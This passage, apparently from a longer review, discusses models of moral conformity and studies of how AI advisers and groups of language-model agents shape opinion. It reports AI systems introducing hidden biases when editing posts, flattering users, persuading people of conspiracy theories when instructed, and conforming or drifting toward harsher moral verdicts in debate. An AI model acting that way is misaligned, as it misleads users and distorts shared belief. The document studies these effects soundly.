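Going along with others can also be a reasonable response to moral disagreement. *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* (Gaus, 2018) describes two people, Alf and Betty, who each conscientiously favour a different rule of justice. How they act depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. The table gives Alf's ranking in each of two games, and Betty's ranking mirrors his.

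| Alf's ranking | Go Your Own Way | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Both follow Alf's rule | Both follow Alf's rule |
| Second | Each follows their own rule | Both follow Betty's rule |
| Third | Each follows the other's rule | Each follows their own rule |
| Worst | Both follow Betty's rule | Each follows the other's rule |

In Go Your Own Way, the only equilibrium is for Alf and Betty each to follow their own rule. Each then sees the other as a wrongdoer, and attempts to punish can lead to a feud. In Reconciliation, it is an equilibrium for both to follow Alf's rule, and also for both to follow Betty's. Which game they play depends on how much each cares about sharing a rule and how much less just each thinks the other's rule is than their own.

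Philosophers in the social contract tradition look for terms on which everyone could agree. In *Self-organizing moral systems*, Gaus (2018) objects that this assumes a single answer to how far people should compromise, when people disagree about that too. Gaus instead uses agent-based models in which each agent acts on its own view of justice, including how much compromise matters, and responds to what others do. In these models, making the agents more diverse sometimes made agreement more likely.

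A small example (not one of Gaus's) shows one way this can happen. Suppose an agent scores a rule by how just it seems, plus k times the share of others who follow it. With two rules on offer, let g be the gap in justice that the agent sees between them. The agent gives up its favourite when the share of others following the alternative exceeds

(1 + g/k) / 2

Gaus's two questions thus give each person a threshold much like Granovetter's. If g is as large as k, no number of others is enough to reach that threshold.

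In a group of ten people with k = 0.5, suppose five favour a lenient rule, with a gap of 0.2 and a threshold of 70%, and five favour a strict rule, with a gap of 0.1 and a threshold of 60%. Each person sees five of the other nine, or 56%, following the other rule. This is below both thresholds, so nobody switches and the group stays split.

Suppose instead that the gaps for the lenient rule's supporters are 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35, which still average 0.2. The least committed supporter now has a threshold of 55% and switches. The next has a threshold of 65%, sees six of the nine others (67%) following the strict rule, and switches too. The others follow in turn until all ten share the strict rule.

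Diversity has produced agreement, but on the rule that is worse by the agents' own scores. The five who gave way lose a total of 1.0 in justice, whereas if the group had agreed on the lenient rule, its opponents would have lost only 0.5. That agreement would also have been stable, and the group would have reached it if two supporters of the strict rule had given way first.

The Reconciliation game assumes that each person would rather share either rule than go separate ways. If Betty found Alf's rule intolerable, the game would not describe their situation. This assumption excludes rules that a participant cannot accept, but a shared rule can still harm those who have no say in it, such as farm animals.

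*Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* describes a model in which different behaviours coexist when people gain less from conforming than from doing what they prefer. That coexistence may disappear once people can punish one another.

Gaus argues that punishment helps to stabilise cooperation when people morally endorse the rule they share. But to an outsider, such a community may look just like one in an emperor's dilemma. In the wine experiment, the difference appeared only when people could give their judgements in private.

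## Adding an AI system that learns from people and advises them

In the models described so far, people influence one another directly. An AI adviser can learn from everyone's opinions and then influence those opinions by answering everyone's questions. Qiu and colleagues' lock-in hypothesis is that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change. They support it with a mathematical model, a simulation and a study of real chat logs.

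### How people's own views come back to them as advice

Suppose 100 people and an AI adviser are trying to estimate what share of released prisoners reoffend. In every round, each person measures this share with a random error. Each person keeps a private belief, which is the average of their own measurements, and a shared belief, which combines that average with whatever the AI last told them. Of these two beliefs, the AI can access only the shared one.

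The model also tracks confidence, which one can think of as the number of measurements a belief seems to rest on. The confidence of agent i in its shared belief is

qᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t+1) + wᵢ₁q₁(t) + … + wᵢₙqₙ(t)

where pᵢ is the number of measurements that i has really made, qⱼ is j's confidence in its own shared belief, and wᵢⱼ is how much i trusts j. The shared belief is an average of i's private belief and the others' shared beliefs, weighted by the terms of this sum. Trust of 1 means that i takes j's confidence at face value. With trust of 0.1, i treats a belief that seems to rest on 50 measurements as if it rested on five.

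The trust matrix is the table of all these weights. Each agent's weights need not add up to 1, as they do in DeGroot's averaging model, so confidence can grow much faster than the evidence. With one AI and many users who never talk to each other, only two numbers matter: λ1, the AI's trust in each user, and λ2, each user's trust in the AI.

Suppose both are 0.12, each of the 100 users has made one measurement, and the AI makes none of its own. The AI's belief then has a confidence of 100 × 0.12 = 12, and each user who consults it gains 0.12 × 12 = 1.44 measurements' worth of confidence. This first answer is useful because 99% of it comes from other people. But the users' shared beliefs now include the AI's answer, and the AI learns from those beliefs as if they were fresh evidence. When users consult it again, the same 100 measurements increase each user's confidence by another 1.44 × 1.44,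 or about 2.07, even though nobody has measured anything new.

The mistake is to treat the AI's answer as independent of what it learned from its users. Qiu and colleagues think people also make this mistake in reality. Many people see a chatbot as an objective third party, and developers train it on human feedback as though the chatbot had not already influenced the people who give it.

### When the group misses the truth

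Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never reaches the truth if

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

where N counts the AI and its users, so N − 1 is the number of users. The left-hand side is the factor by which a piece of evidence grows or shrinks on each trip from the users to the AI and back. The table compares two levels of trust for 100 users.

| Trust on both sides | (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 | Weight of a measurement's tenth return (a fresh one = 1) | Long-run result |
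|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.01 | The group reaches the truth |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | 38 | The group settles on a wrong figure |

If the product is exactly 1, the group still reaches the truth but becomes overconfident on the way. For other networks, the general condition is that the spectral radius of the trust matrix exceeds 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which listening alone eventually multiplies confidence each round.

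Above the threshold, old evidence gains weight faster than new evidence arrives. When trust is 0.12, the first ten rounds of measurements account for about 84% of the final belief, however many rounds follow.

The theorem shows that the error never disappears, but it can be small. If the users' errors are independent, they average out quite well over the first dozen or so rounds with 100 people. In this example, the model's equations give a final error of about 3% of the typical error in a single measurement. The final error is much larger if the early evidence misleads everyone in the same direction. Suppose all the figures in the first ten rounds come from a report that overstates reoffending by 10 percentage points. With trust of 0.12, the group's estimate settles about 8 points too high, whereas with trust of 0.08, later evidence gradually corrects the mistake.

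With a million users, mutual trust of just over 0.001 is enough to cross the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust each opinion less as the group grows, and that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends. If a personal assistant learns from only one user, λ1 × λ2 must exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other more than itself.

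The loop depends on double counting, so it should weaken if the AI can recognise reports that merely repeat earlier ones. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) offers some support for this. In simulated loops where people relayed an AI's reports without adding evidence, training language models to discount the relayed reports reduced drift and related errors by 65–91% on average.

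### If there is no right answer

The theorem assumes that there is a true figure and that people keep getting evidence about it, and a moral question may not meet those conditions. A moral realist could treat people's intuitions as noisy measurements of the moral truth. But the model also assumes that people's errors are independent, and people who grow up in the same society probably share many moral errors. They would converge on those shared errors even without an AI.

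If there is no common truth, one can adapt the model by giving each user their own values, which they gradually discover through private reflection (this version is not one of Qiu and colleagues'). Let c stand for (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2. As long as c is below 1, a user's view in the long run is

(1 − c) × the user's own values + c × the group's average

Suppose Anna's own values put her support for a harsh punishment at 0.2, while the group's average is 0.5. With mutual trust of 0.05, c is 0.25 and she ends up at about 0.28. With trust of 0.08, c is 0.64 and she ends up at about 0.39. That level of trust was safe for estimating reoffending, but here it moves Anna most of the way from her own values to the average. Above the threshold, everyone ends up with the same view and her own values no longer matter. Someone who prizes agreement may welcome the shift towards the average, but someone who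 thinks people should live by their own considered values would not.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model values that change over time. Each user has a personal assistant that keeps a running average of the user's past values and pulls the user back towards it. Meanwhile, the values that best suit social conditions keep drifting, and the user learns about them from experience. For one user and a steady drift, the user's values lag behind the best-suited ones by

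drift per step × (pull + update speed) / (update speed × learning speed)

With the model's default settings (a drift of 0.002, a pull of 0.1, an update speed of 0.1 and a learning speed of 0.05), the lag is 0.08. Without the assistant's pull it would be 0.04, and with a pull of 0.5 it would be 0.24. The lag is smaller if the assistant updates faster. The gap between user and assistant is 0.02 whatever the pull, so the user doesn't see a growing disagreement that would warn them that both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

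Users in the model by Tomašev and colleagues adapt slowly but don't get permanently stuck, because experience always brings their values up to date eventually. The model also still has a kind of right answer, since it scores users by how well their values fit current conditions. If a society were drifting towards cruelty, an assistant that kept people close to their old values would do good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary, but the score does not reflect this.

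Qiu and colleagues name two forces that could counteract lock-in: AI abilities that do not come from people, and people's attempts at fact-checking. Both help more with reoffending rates than with how much weight to give a prisoner's suffering. Several other forces are missing from the model:

- People talk to one another. In the equations this makes lock-in more likely, since any extra trust adds to the double counting, but friends can also ask each other where an opinion came from.
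- Some people hold on to their convictions whatever an adviser tells them, and those whom a rule hurts have a standing reason to object to it.
- People may use several AI systems. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, found that when AI systems learn from AI-generated text, a diverse set of models keeps up its performance better than a few dominant ones.
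- Developers also shape a model's values through their own guidelines, which could either break the loop or impose a bias on everyone.

New generations would not necessarily help, because a newcomer who trusts the AI as much as everyone else does takes on the group's accumulated certainty the first time they ask it a question.

### A hundred simulated users and a year of real chats

To test the hypothesis on opinions in plain English, Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The same model played an adviser that learned the group's beliefs. The four topics came from an online debating forum, and one was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, each simulated person consulted the adviser and restated their belief in under ten words. Another model then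 placed each statement on a scale from 0 to 1.

Diversity fell on all four topics, and the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9. This held across eight runs. On Ginsburg, the agents started in two camps with an overall average of about 0.5. After 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9, whereas plain averaging would have left them in the middle.

The prompts probably contributed to this. They told the agents that the adviser had expertise, assigned them a level of trust in it, forbade them to call the issue complex and required an unambiguous stance. Unlike the people in the mathematical model, the agents also received no new evidence that could have pulled them back. The simulation shows that language models can behave this way under those rules, but real users may ignore a chatbot or stay undecided.

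The chat-log study used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts mentioned in the conversations and arranged them in a tree in which related concepts share a branch. Their main measure of diversity is low when two concepts drawn at random from people's messages tend to share a small branch. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

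The diversity of these concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have discovered more uses for chatbots over time. They found firmer evidence around the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Gradual social changes are unlikely to produce such sudden turns. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two of these losses were statistically significant.

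Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. The evidence also covers what people wrote about rather than what they believed. Someone who asks about abortion ten times mentions the same concept each time, whether or not they change their mind.

### When an AI edits what people tell one another

An AI can also shift a group's opinion without learning anything from the group. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied AI tools that help people write social media posts. They gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion and the death penalty, and told them to preserve the original meaning. The models still introduced biases. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism. The models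 were positive about atheism when asked directly, so testing their stated opinions would have missed this bias.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when such a tool edits everything people read. Each person's view in the next round is

s × their starting view + (1 − s) × the average of the edited views they read

where s is their stubbornness. The simplest version of the tool keeps a share m of each view and replaces the rest with a fixed view of its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the group's average eventually shifts by

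one-off bias × (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

where the one-off bias is the average change the tool makes the first time.

Suppose a group's average support for a punishment is 0.4, the tool's fixed view is 0.8, and m is 0.9. A single round of editing shifts the average view expressed in posts by only 0.04. If stubbornness, s, is 0.3, the group's average support eventually shifts by almost twice that, to 0.48. If s is 0.1, it ends at 0.59, past the 0.5 midpoint. The tool has more effect on less stubborn people because they absorb more of the edited views of others, and the tool then edits the posts they write under that influence.

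In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, 60% of whom used the tool, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

In the model, people's starting views always influence them, so the group would leave this bad equilibrium and return to 0.4 if they stopped using the tool. The size of the shift is less certain than the editing bias that causes it. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured how language models change texts, but they assumed that readers take the edited posts as the writers' real views and respond according to the formula.

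They also found that a single instruction can create such a bias. On X, users can ask the AI model Grok to explain a post. The researchers tested Grok with this feature's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they removed the instruction to challenge mainstream narratives.

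### Flattery and the loss of unusual ideas

The adviser in Qiu and colleagues' model gives everyone the same answer, which draws the group together. A flattering chatbot repeats each user's own view, so it can leave a group just as divided as before, with its members more certain. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why even a perfectly rational user may be misled this way. Suppose Ben suspects that harsh sentences deter crime and asks for examples. A flattering AI gives him only cases that fit his theory, but he assumes they are a fair sample. He becomes more confident but no more likely to be right.

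*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models users of flattering chatbots who also influence one another. Each user's state is positive if they believe something false and negative if they believe the truth. The chatbot's flattery creates two stable states, one false and one true, and users conform to their neighbours. Without intervention, the simulated group stays in the false state.

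Ghosh and colleagues then turn a few well-connected users into "teachers", who ignore their neighbours and move steadily towards the truth. The teachers influence the others until the false state is no longer stable and the whole group tips towards the truth. On a fixed budget, a few fast teachers tip the group sooner than many slow ones if the teachers start more wrong than the group's average at the tipping point, while many slow teachers do better if they start less wrong. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the teachers move towards the truth, but on a moral question, well-connected people who moved steadily towards a cruel view could tip a group in the same way.

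AI may also narrow what people think about simply because it is cheap. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models people who can learn from the full range of human knowledge or pay less for AI-generated content, which mostly covers common ideas. If people choose the AI too often, unusual ideas drop out of public view, and later generations may not know they are missing anything. With a 20% discount on AI content, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. People who know how valuable rare ideas can be may still pay to find them, and enough such people can prevent this loss of ideas.

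This can happen even if no single answer is wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports Peterson's example of someone who asks what causes inflation and is told only "monetary policy". Peterson notes that many real questions "do not have well-defined, verifiably true and false answers". That makes the idea relevant to moral debate, although the 2.3 figure depends on having a truth to measure against. Opposition to slavery was once an unusual view, and an adviser that gave people only the most common opinions of the day would have made it harder to find.

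Later models describe related risks. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, people who work things out for themselves also add to a common stock of knowledge, which declines when they let AI agents do the work. A critique, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), objects that this result depends on how much people reduce their own effort when AI helps them, which the first paper did not measure. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) finds that moderate use of AI can go along with healthy growth in knowledge, while heavy reliance can make the system collapse.

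### Experiments with mixed groups

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how AI members affect agreement in real groups. Each group had 24 members, who met in random pairs for 40 rounds. In every round, each partner wrote one sentence describing the same abstract shape, and both earned more when their sentences were more similar. The human players knew that some partners might be AI systems, but not how many. The table shows how similar the whole group's descriptions were in the final round.

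| Share of AI members | Human members | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

When a group had three AI members, they tended to adopt the humans' way of describing the shape, with words like "rabbit" and "sit", and agreement rose slightly. When a third or half of the members were AI, people moved towards the AI members' descriptions, but the group as a whole agreed less. When three-quarters of the members (18) were AI, the group agreed again, but it adopted the AI members' way of describing the shape, with words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

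Chen and colleagues also asked the players what they thought, and found that the more AI members a group had, the less its human members agreed with the final description. In most groups, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI, but this reluctance disappeared where AI members were the majority. As with unpopular norms, people went along with descriptions they did not much like.

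There was only one group for each share of AI members, so the dip at a third could partly reflect who happened to be in that group. The dip also depended on the AI model. When Chen and colleagues repeated that condition with a weaker model, similarity was 0.73. Participants were also naming shapes, which gave them no moral reason to object to a name. People might resist an AI majority for longer if they were defending a conviction and earned nothing by matching.

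### Whether AI persuades people better of true things

A population is less likely to settle on false beliefs if AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth than when it argues for falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief in the first three experiments, which all used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

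| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the AI was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. In the first experiment, people's trust in AI rose even when the AI had misled them. This is worrying because, in the lock-in model, greater trust pushes a group towards the threshold.

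Other results were more encouraging. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. When the AI then corrected its own false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. Of the four models tested in the fourth experiment, all among the most advanced of the time, three promoted the theories effectively. The other, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, usually argued against them despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. People were also more careful in public than in private. Arguments against a theory greatly reduced their willingness to post in support of it, while arguments in favour had little effect.

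Costello and colleagues studied checkable claims, and 91% of the theories were false. Participants also heard the correction right after the conversation, before any mistaken belief could spread to other people or into an AI's training data.

The accuracy instruction would probably help less in a moral debate. Even with it, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories somewhat by selecting true facts that seemed to support them. An AI arguing for the death penalty could likewise cite accurate facts about murderers who killed again and the grief of victims' families, but omit wrongful convictions.

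## Groups of AI agents that debate moral questions

AI agents now often work in teams, so a group of them may settle a moral question without any person taking part. Testing each agent alone may not show how the group will judge. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a team of medical agents whose discussion makes them willing to sacrifice a patient for the greater good.

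These groups differ from most of the simulations described so far because nobody wrote a rule for how the agents update their views. A researcher can choose who hears whom and what instructions the agents get, but has to infer from their behaviour how their views change.

### Harming one person to save others

Keshmirian and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. The dilemmas included "personal" ones, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, and "impersonal" ones, such as flipping a switch with the same result. Each model first judged the dilemmas alone, rating a harmful choice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Two or three copies of the same model then discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to seek a consensus. After the discussion, each copy gave a private rating.

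In personal dilemmas, the groups found the harm more acceptable than the same models did alone. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high. For example, if a model alone gave a rating of 5 or more 20% of the time, a group would give one about 31% of the time. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly from each other. Gemma 3 shifted most and GPT-4.1 least, and GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three.

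One published discussion between two agents shows how this can happen. They considered a wartime dilemma in which a parent must hand over one of two children for lethal experiments, or the enemy will take both. The agents initially rated handing one over at 2 and 3. Both were at 5 by the third round, and they finished at 6. They added few new considerations after the second round. They mostly praised each other's points about coercion and "moral resilience", and one kept suggesting that the score might still be too low.

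A higher rating is not necessarily worse. Both children would die if the parent refused to choose, so a utilitarian would welcome the shift, though someone who thinks a parent must never hand over a child would not.

Groups of people shift in the same direction. Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami reported this in 2022 and proposed that it happens because being in a group reduces stress and negative emotion. In 2025 Marta Rokosz and colleagues compared three possible causes: caring more about consequences, caring less about moral rules, and being less reluctant to act. Only the first explained the shift in people.

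The causes seem to vary among language models. In groups, five of the six models agreed more strongly with statements that approve of harming some people for the greater good. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when the benefits were large, while Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some choices with worse outcomes. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but their figures for individual models mostly show a decrease or no clear change, so greater impartiality is a doubtful explanation.

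There are two further reasons for caution. On a separate set of dilemmas about harmful actions, two models became more accepting in groups, one became less accepting, and three did not change significantly. The comparison is uneven, because each model answered only once when alone, while the groups had six rounds. A model that reconsidered its own answer six times might have shifted too.

### Who gives way when models disagree

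Copies of one model tend to start with similar views. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) instead had different models debate the 1,000 everyday quarrels that had most divided commenters in a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, a woman objects that her partner accepted his daughter's thanks for a dinner the couple paid for from their joint account. The models could blame the poster, the other side, everyone or no one, or they could ask for more information.

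In the first format, two models answered at the same time, read each other's reasons if they disagreed, and answered again, for up to four rounds. The table shows the share of the 1,000 quarrels in which the models agreed in the first round, and the share in which each model changed its first verdict.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1% | GPT 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
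| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

GPT-4.1 appears to change its answer very rarely here, but it was easily influenced when the models took turns. When Claude answered first, GPT agreed with it in the first round almost 90% of the time. When GPT answered first, Claude agreed only about 40% of the time, less often than when neither could see the other's answer.

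Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates to separate each language model's tendency to follow the others from its tendency to repeat its own earlier verdict. If GPT would otherwise be equally likely to give either of two verdicts, and another model has just given one of them in the same round, GPT has a 90% chance of giving the same one. The chance is 84% for Gemini and 51% for Claude. GPT was also the most likely to repeat its own earlier verdict. A tendency to stick with whichever verdict was already in the conversation could explain both patterns.

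When AI models debate who is to blame for a quarrel, the order in which they speak can decide the verdict. When answering independently, GPT cleared the person who posted the story in about 80% of quarrels, compared with just over half for Claude and Gemini. In debates among all three, the group cleared that person in over 70% of cases if GPT spoke first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared if Claude spoke second. These groups reached consensus on virtually every quarrel, although people disagree about them.

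Some of the agreement may reflect real persuasion. When models resolved an initial disagreement, the values they cited became 30–60% more similar, compared with 6–17% when they failed to agree. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT's appeals to personal freedom, while GPT most often took up empathy. But a model that changed its verdict for some other reason would also need to cite new values to justify the new verdict.

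When the instructions gave agreement more weight, GPT changed its verdict five times as often when debating Claude, but the share of quarrels that ended in agreement rose only from 90.6% to 93.8%. Because the models answered simultaneously, they sometimes swapped positions, like the two people who each adopt the other's view in the averaging model. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, and newer versions have since replaced all three models.

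### How a majority takes over

Nobody can check whether the Reddit verdicts improved, but *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) used multiple-choice questions with correct answers, about science and common misconceptions. Groups of 6 to 24 agents answered, saw how many others had chosen each option, without any arguments, and revised their answers over three rounds.

The outcome depended sharply on where the group started. On the questions about misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached the correct consensus 71–100% of the time, depending on the run. Groups that began mostly wrong did so 0–32% of the time, a drop Hu calls "the cliff."

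A short formula approximates where the cliff lies. Let p be the share of agents who start with the right answer, μ the share of the others who agree on the same wrong answer, and r the confidence of the wrong agents relative to the right ones. If agents adopt the most popular answer, weighted by confidence, the right answer wins when p > (1 − p) × μ × r. The tipping point is therefore

p* = μr / (1 + μr)

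With Hu's averages of 0.61 for μ and 0.95 for r, it is about 0.37. The right answer can win from a minority because the wrong agents are divided among several options. (Hu treats the formula as an illustration, since hiding the agents' confidence made no difference to the results.)

Ideally, a filter would let agents correct their mistakes but stop them from abandoning right answers. To do this, it would have to identify which first answers were right. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the best signals Hu found identified the right one 64–89% of the time, depending on the model and test. Hu estimates that preventing the collapse on the hardest questions would require about 96% accuracy.

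Other remedies failed too. Altering a model's internal activity to make it trust itself more changed how often it revised its answers, but within the useful range it did not separate good revisions from bad ones. Larger groups did no better, and groups that mixed different models scored below their best member. A correct minority lost 71–100% of the time, whereas in Solomon Asch's experiments on people, one ally was enough to help someone resist a wrong majority. Avoiding a false impression of unanimity did help. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when all their peers gave the same wrong answer as when the peers were divided.

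The argument about filters applies to moral questions only if those questions have right answers. The majority effect does not need that assumption, and it could be stronger on moral questions. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who rejects one verdict holds the other, so μ is 1. If both sides are equally confident, the tipping point is one half, and the group settles on whichever verdict starts with a majority (this extension is not Hu's). Hu recommends giving the group outside information, such as search results or an independent check. In a moral debate, that would help only with the factual claims.

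### Conforming to fit in

People follow a majority partly because they treat other people's views as evidence (informational conformity) and partly to gain acceptance or avoid conflict (normative conformity). In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for both in six language models.

The model had to vote on whether a banana or an apple should decorate a room, a question with no correct answer. According to its instructions, it privately preferred one fruit and several colleagues preferred the other. In some runs the ballot was secret, and in others everyone would see how the model had voted. The colleagues' opinions were the same in both, so if the model switched to their choice more often in the open ballot, new information about the fruit could not be the reason.

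Four of the six models switched more often in the open ballot. Five switched more often when the vote would count in a performance review, including GPT-5.1, which had hardly reacted to the open ballot alone. Five also followed their colleagues more when those colleagues had seen the room, which suggests informational conformity. Four models were more likely to follow a speaker whom others had supported in past meetings, and three were more likely to follow a stranger who wore the same colour shirt as that speaker.

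Unlike Hu's questions, these votes have no correct answer, which makes them closer to moral questions, but they are far less serious. The experimenters assigned the preference without giving a reason for it, so a model might take longer to conform on a question about cruelty than on one about fruit. If models conform in this way on moral questions, an open debate could produce the same gap between public and private views as an unpopular norm. The wartime discussion that Keshmirian and colleagues published shows no such gap, since one agent's private rating stayed at 6 and the other's rose to 7.

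### When the network matters little

Under repeated averaging, changing seats could move Anna, Ben and Carl across the midpoint. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested whether language models average at all. Eight small models gave the probability that a claim was true, heard another agent's figure, and gave a revised one. Dhayalkar measured the other agent's influence as

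weight = (new view − old view) / (other agent's view − old view)

An agent at 0.35 that hears another agent's view of 0.65 and moves to 0.50 gives that view a weight of 0.5. If it moves to 0.30, away from the other agent, the weight is −0.17. Averaging requires weights between 0 and 1, but when two agents clearly disagreed, 5–24% of updates had a negative weight, depending on the model.

The models also tended to drift in one direction, and even a small drift adds up. If each round raises a group's average by 0.02, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9 after 30 rounds. Some models drifted upwards on both true and false claims, which suggests that they were agreeing with the claim rather than weighing evidence.

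Dhayalkar then simulated populations of 10,000 agents, using a rule fitted to these measurements because running the real models would have cost too much. The network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average belief. Populations based on four of the eight models came to believe false claims. In groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Wording also affected the outcome in one simulated population, which ended at 0.30 when agents stated their views assertively and at 0.61 when they hedged.

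All the claims were factual, although a third of them had no settled answer. A tendency to agree could also affect responses to a moral claim such as "this punishment is just", but nobody has used this method to measure the tendency's size or direction for moral claims.

However, the conclusion about networks is too broad. Each agent in the large simulations heard one randomly chosen neighbour per round. The local majorities and clusters of enforcers in earlier models depend on agents responding to several neighbours at once, so the large simulations could not produce them.

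### Twenty-five agents discuss abortion

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, studied questions closer to moral debate. Groups of 25 agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move to the left. Each agent had an occupation, such as nurse or factory worker, and an assigned starting view, with 12 agents on each side at the start. All the agents in a group ran on the same small model. They wrote two or three sentences per round for ten rounds, and a separate model placed each text on a scale from −1 to +1.

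Fadel and colleagues also ran the same agents alone, so that each could reread only its own earlier text. The study of utilitarian judgements lacked this comparison. The table shows the variance of the agents' views, which is 0 if they all agree and 1 if half are at each extreme.

| Who reads whom | Round 1 | Round 10 | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (agents alone) | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
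| Everyone reads everyone | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |
| Mostly near neighbours, with a few long-range links | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two communities with few links between them | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |

Much of the loss of diversity would have happened without any discussion. Discussion still clearly added to it, since groups ended less diverse than the same agents did alone in 98 of 108 runs, including all 27 about abortion. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a view ended on the same side.

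In all 21 runs that ended in complete agreement, every agent was at the same extreme. Averaging their views would have brought them close to neutral, since the two sides started out balanced. Groups became more extreme on average, while agents that reconsidered their answers alone became more moderate. Discussing an answer with others can therefore have the opposite effect from reconsidering it alone, at least in these small models.

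Groups in which every agent read every other agent lost more diversity than groups with mostly local links. But agents in the locally linked groups also had far fewer neighbours, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when Fadel and colleagues measured diversity using the views that the agents themselves declared.

They tried three ways to slow the loss:

- Each agent kept a private opinion and received instructions to lean on it.
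- Each agent had to reason from its own occupation.
- Each agent saw anonymous arguments grouped by side, with arguments for a vanishing side brought back. It answered twice, with the order of the sides reversed, and changed its view only if both answers moved it in the same direction. Agents that stopped changing also heard a devil's advocate.

The third method worked best. It doubled the average variance in round 10, from 0.113 to 0.226, and no run ended in complete agreement. Variance still fell to half its starting value in 91 of the 108 runs. All three methods delayed this by about one round.

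The model that scored the agents' views also took part in two of the methods, including the best one, so the measured gains may be too large. A rule that makes agents slower to change their minds preserves diversity whether the arguments they resist are good or bad, and Fadel and colleagues did not measure the quality of the arguments. Their simplest advice is to collect each agent's judgement before the agents read one another's responses, since about two-thirds of the groups' total loss had occurred by the second round.

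### A simulated community that runs short of food

Agents can also act on their values instead of debating them. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIVA, a simulated community of 25 GPT-4o agents that work in three factories and consume part of what they earn each day. They can send messages, look for better work, give gifts or attack one another. An agent that runs out of resources disappears from the community.

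A factory's output depends on how many people work there:

output = capacity / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (workers − 6)))

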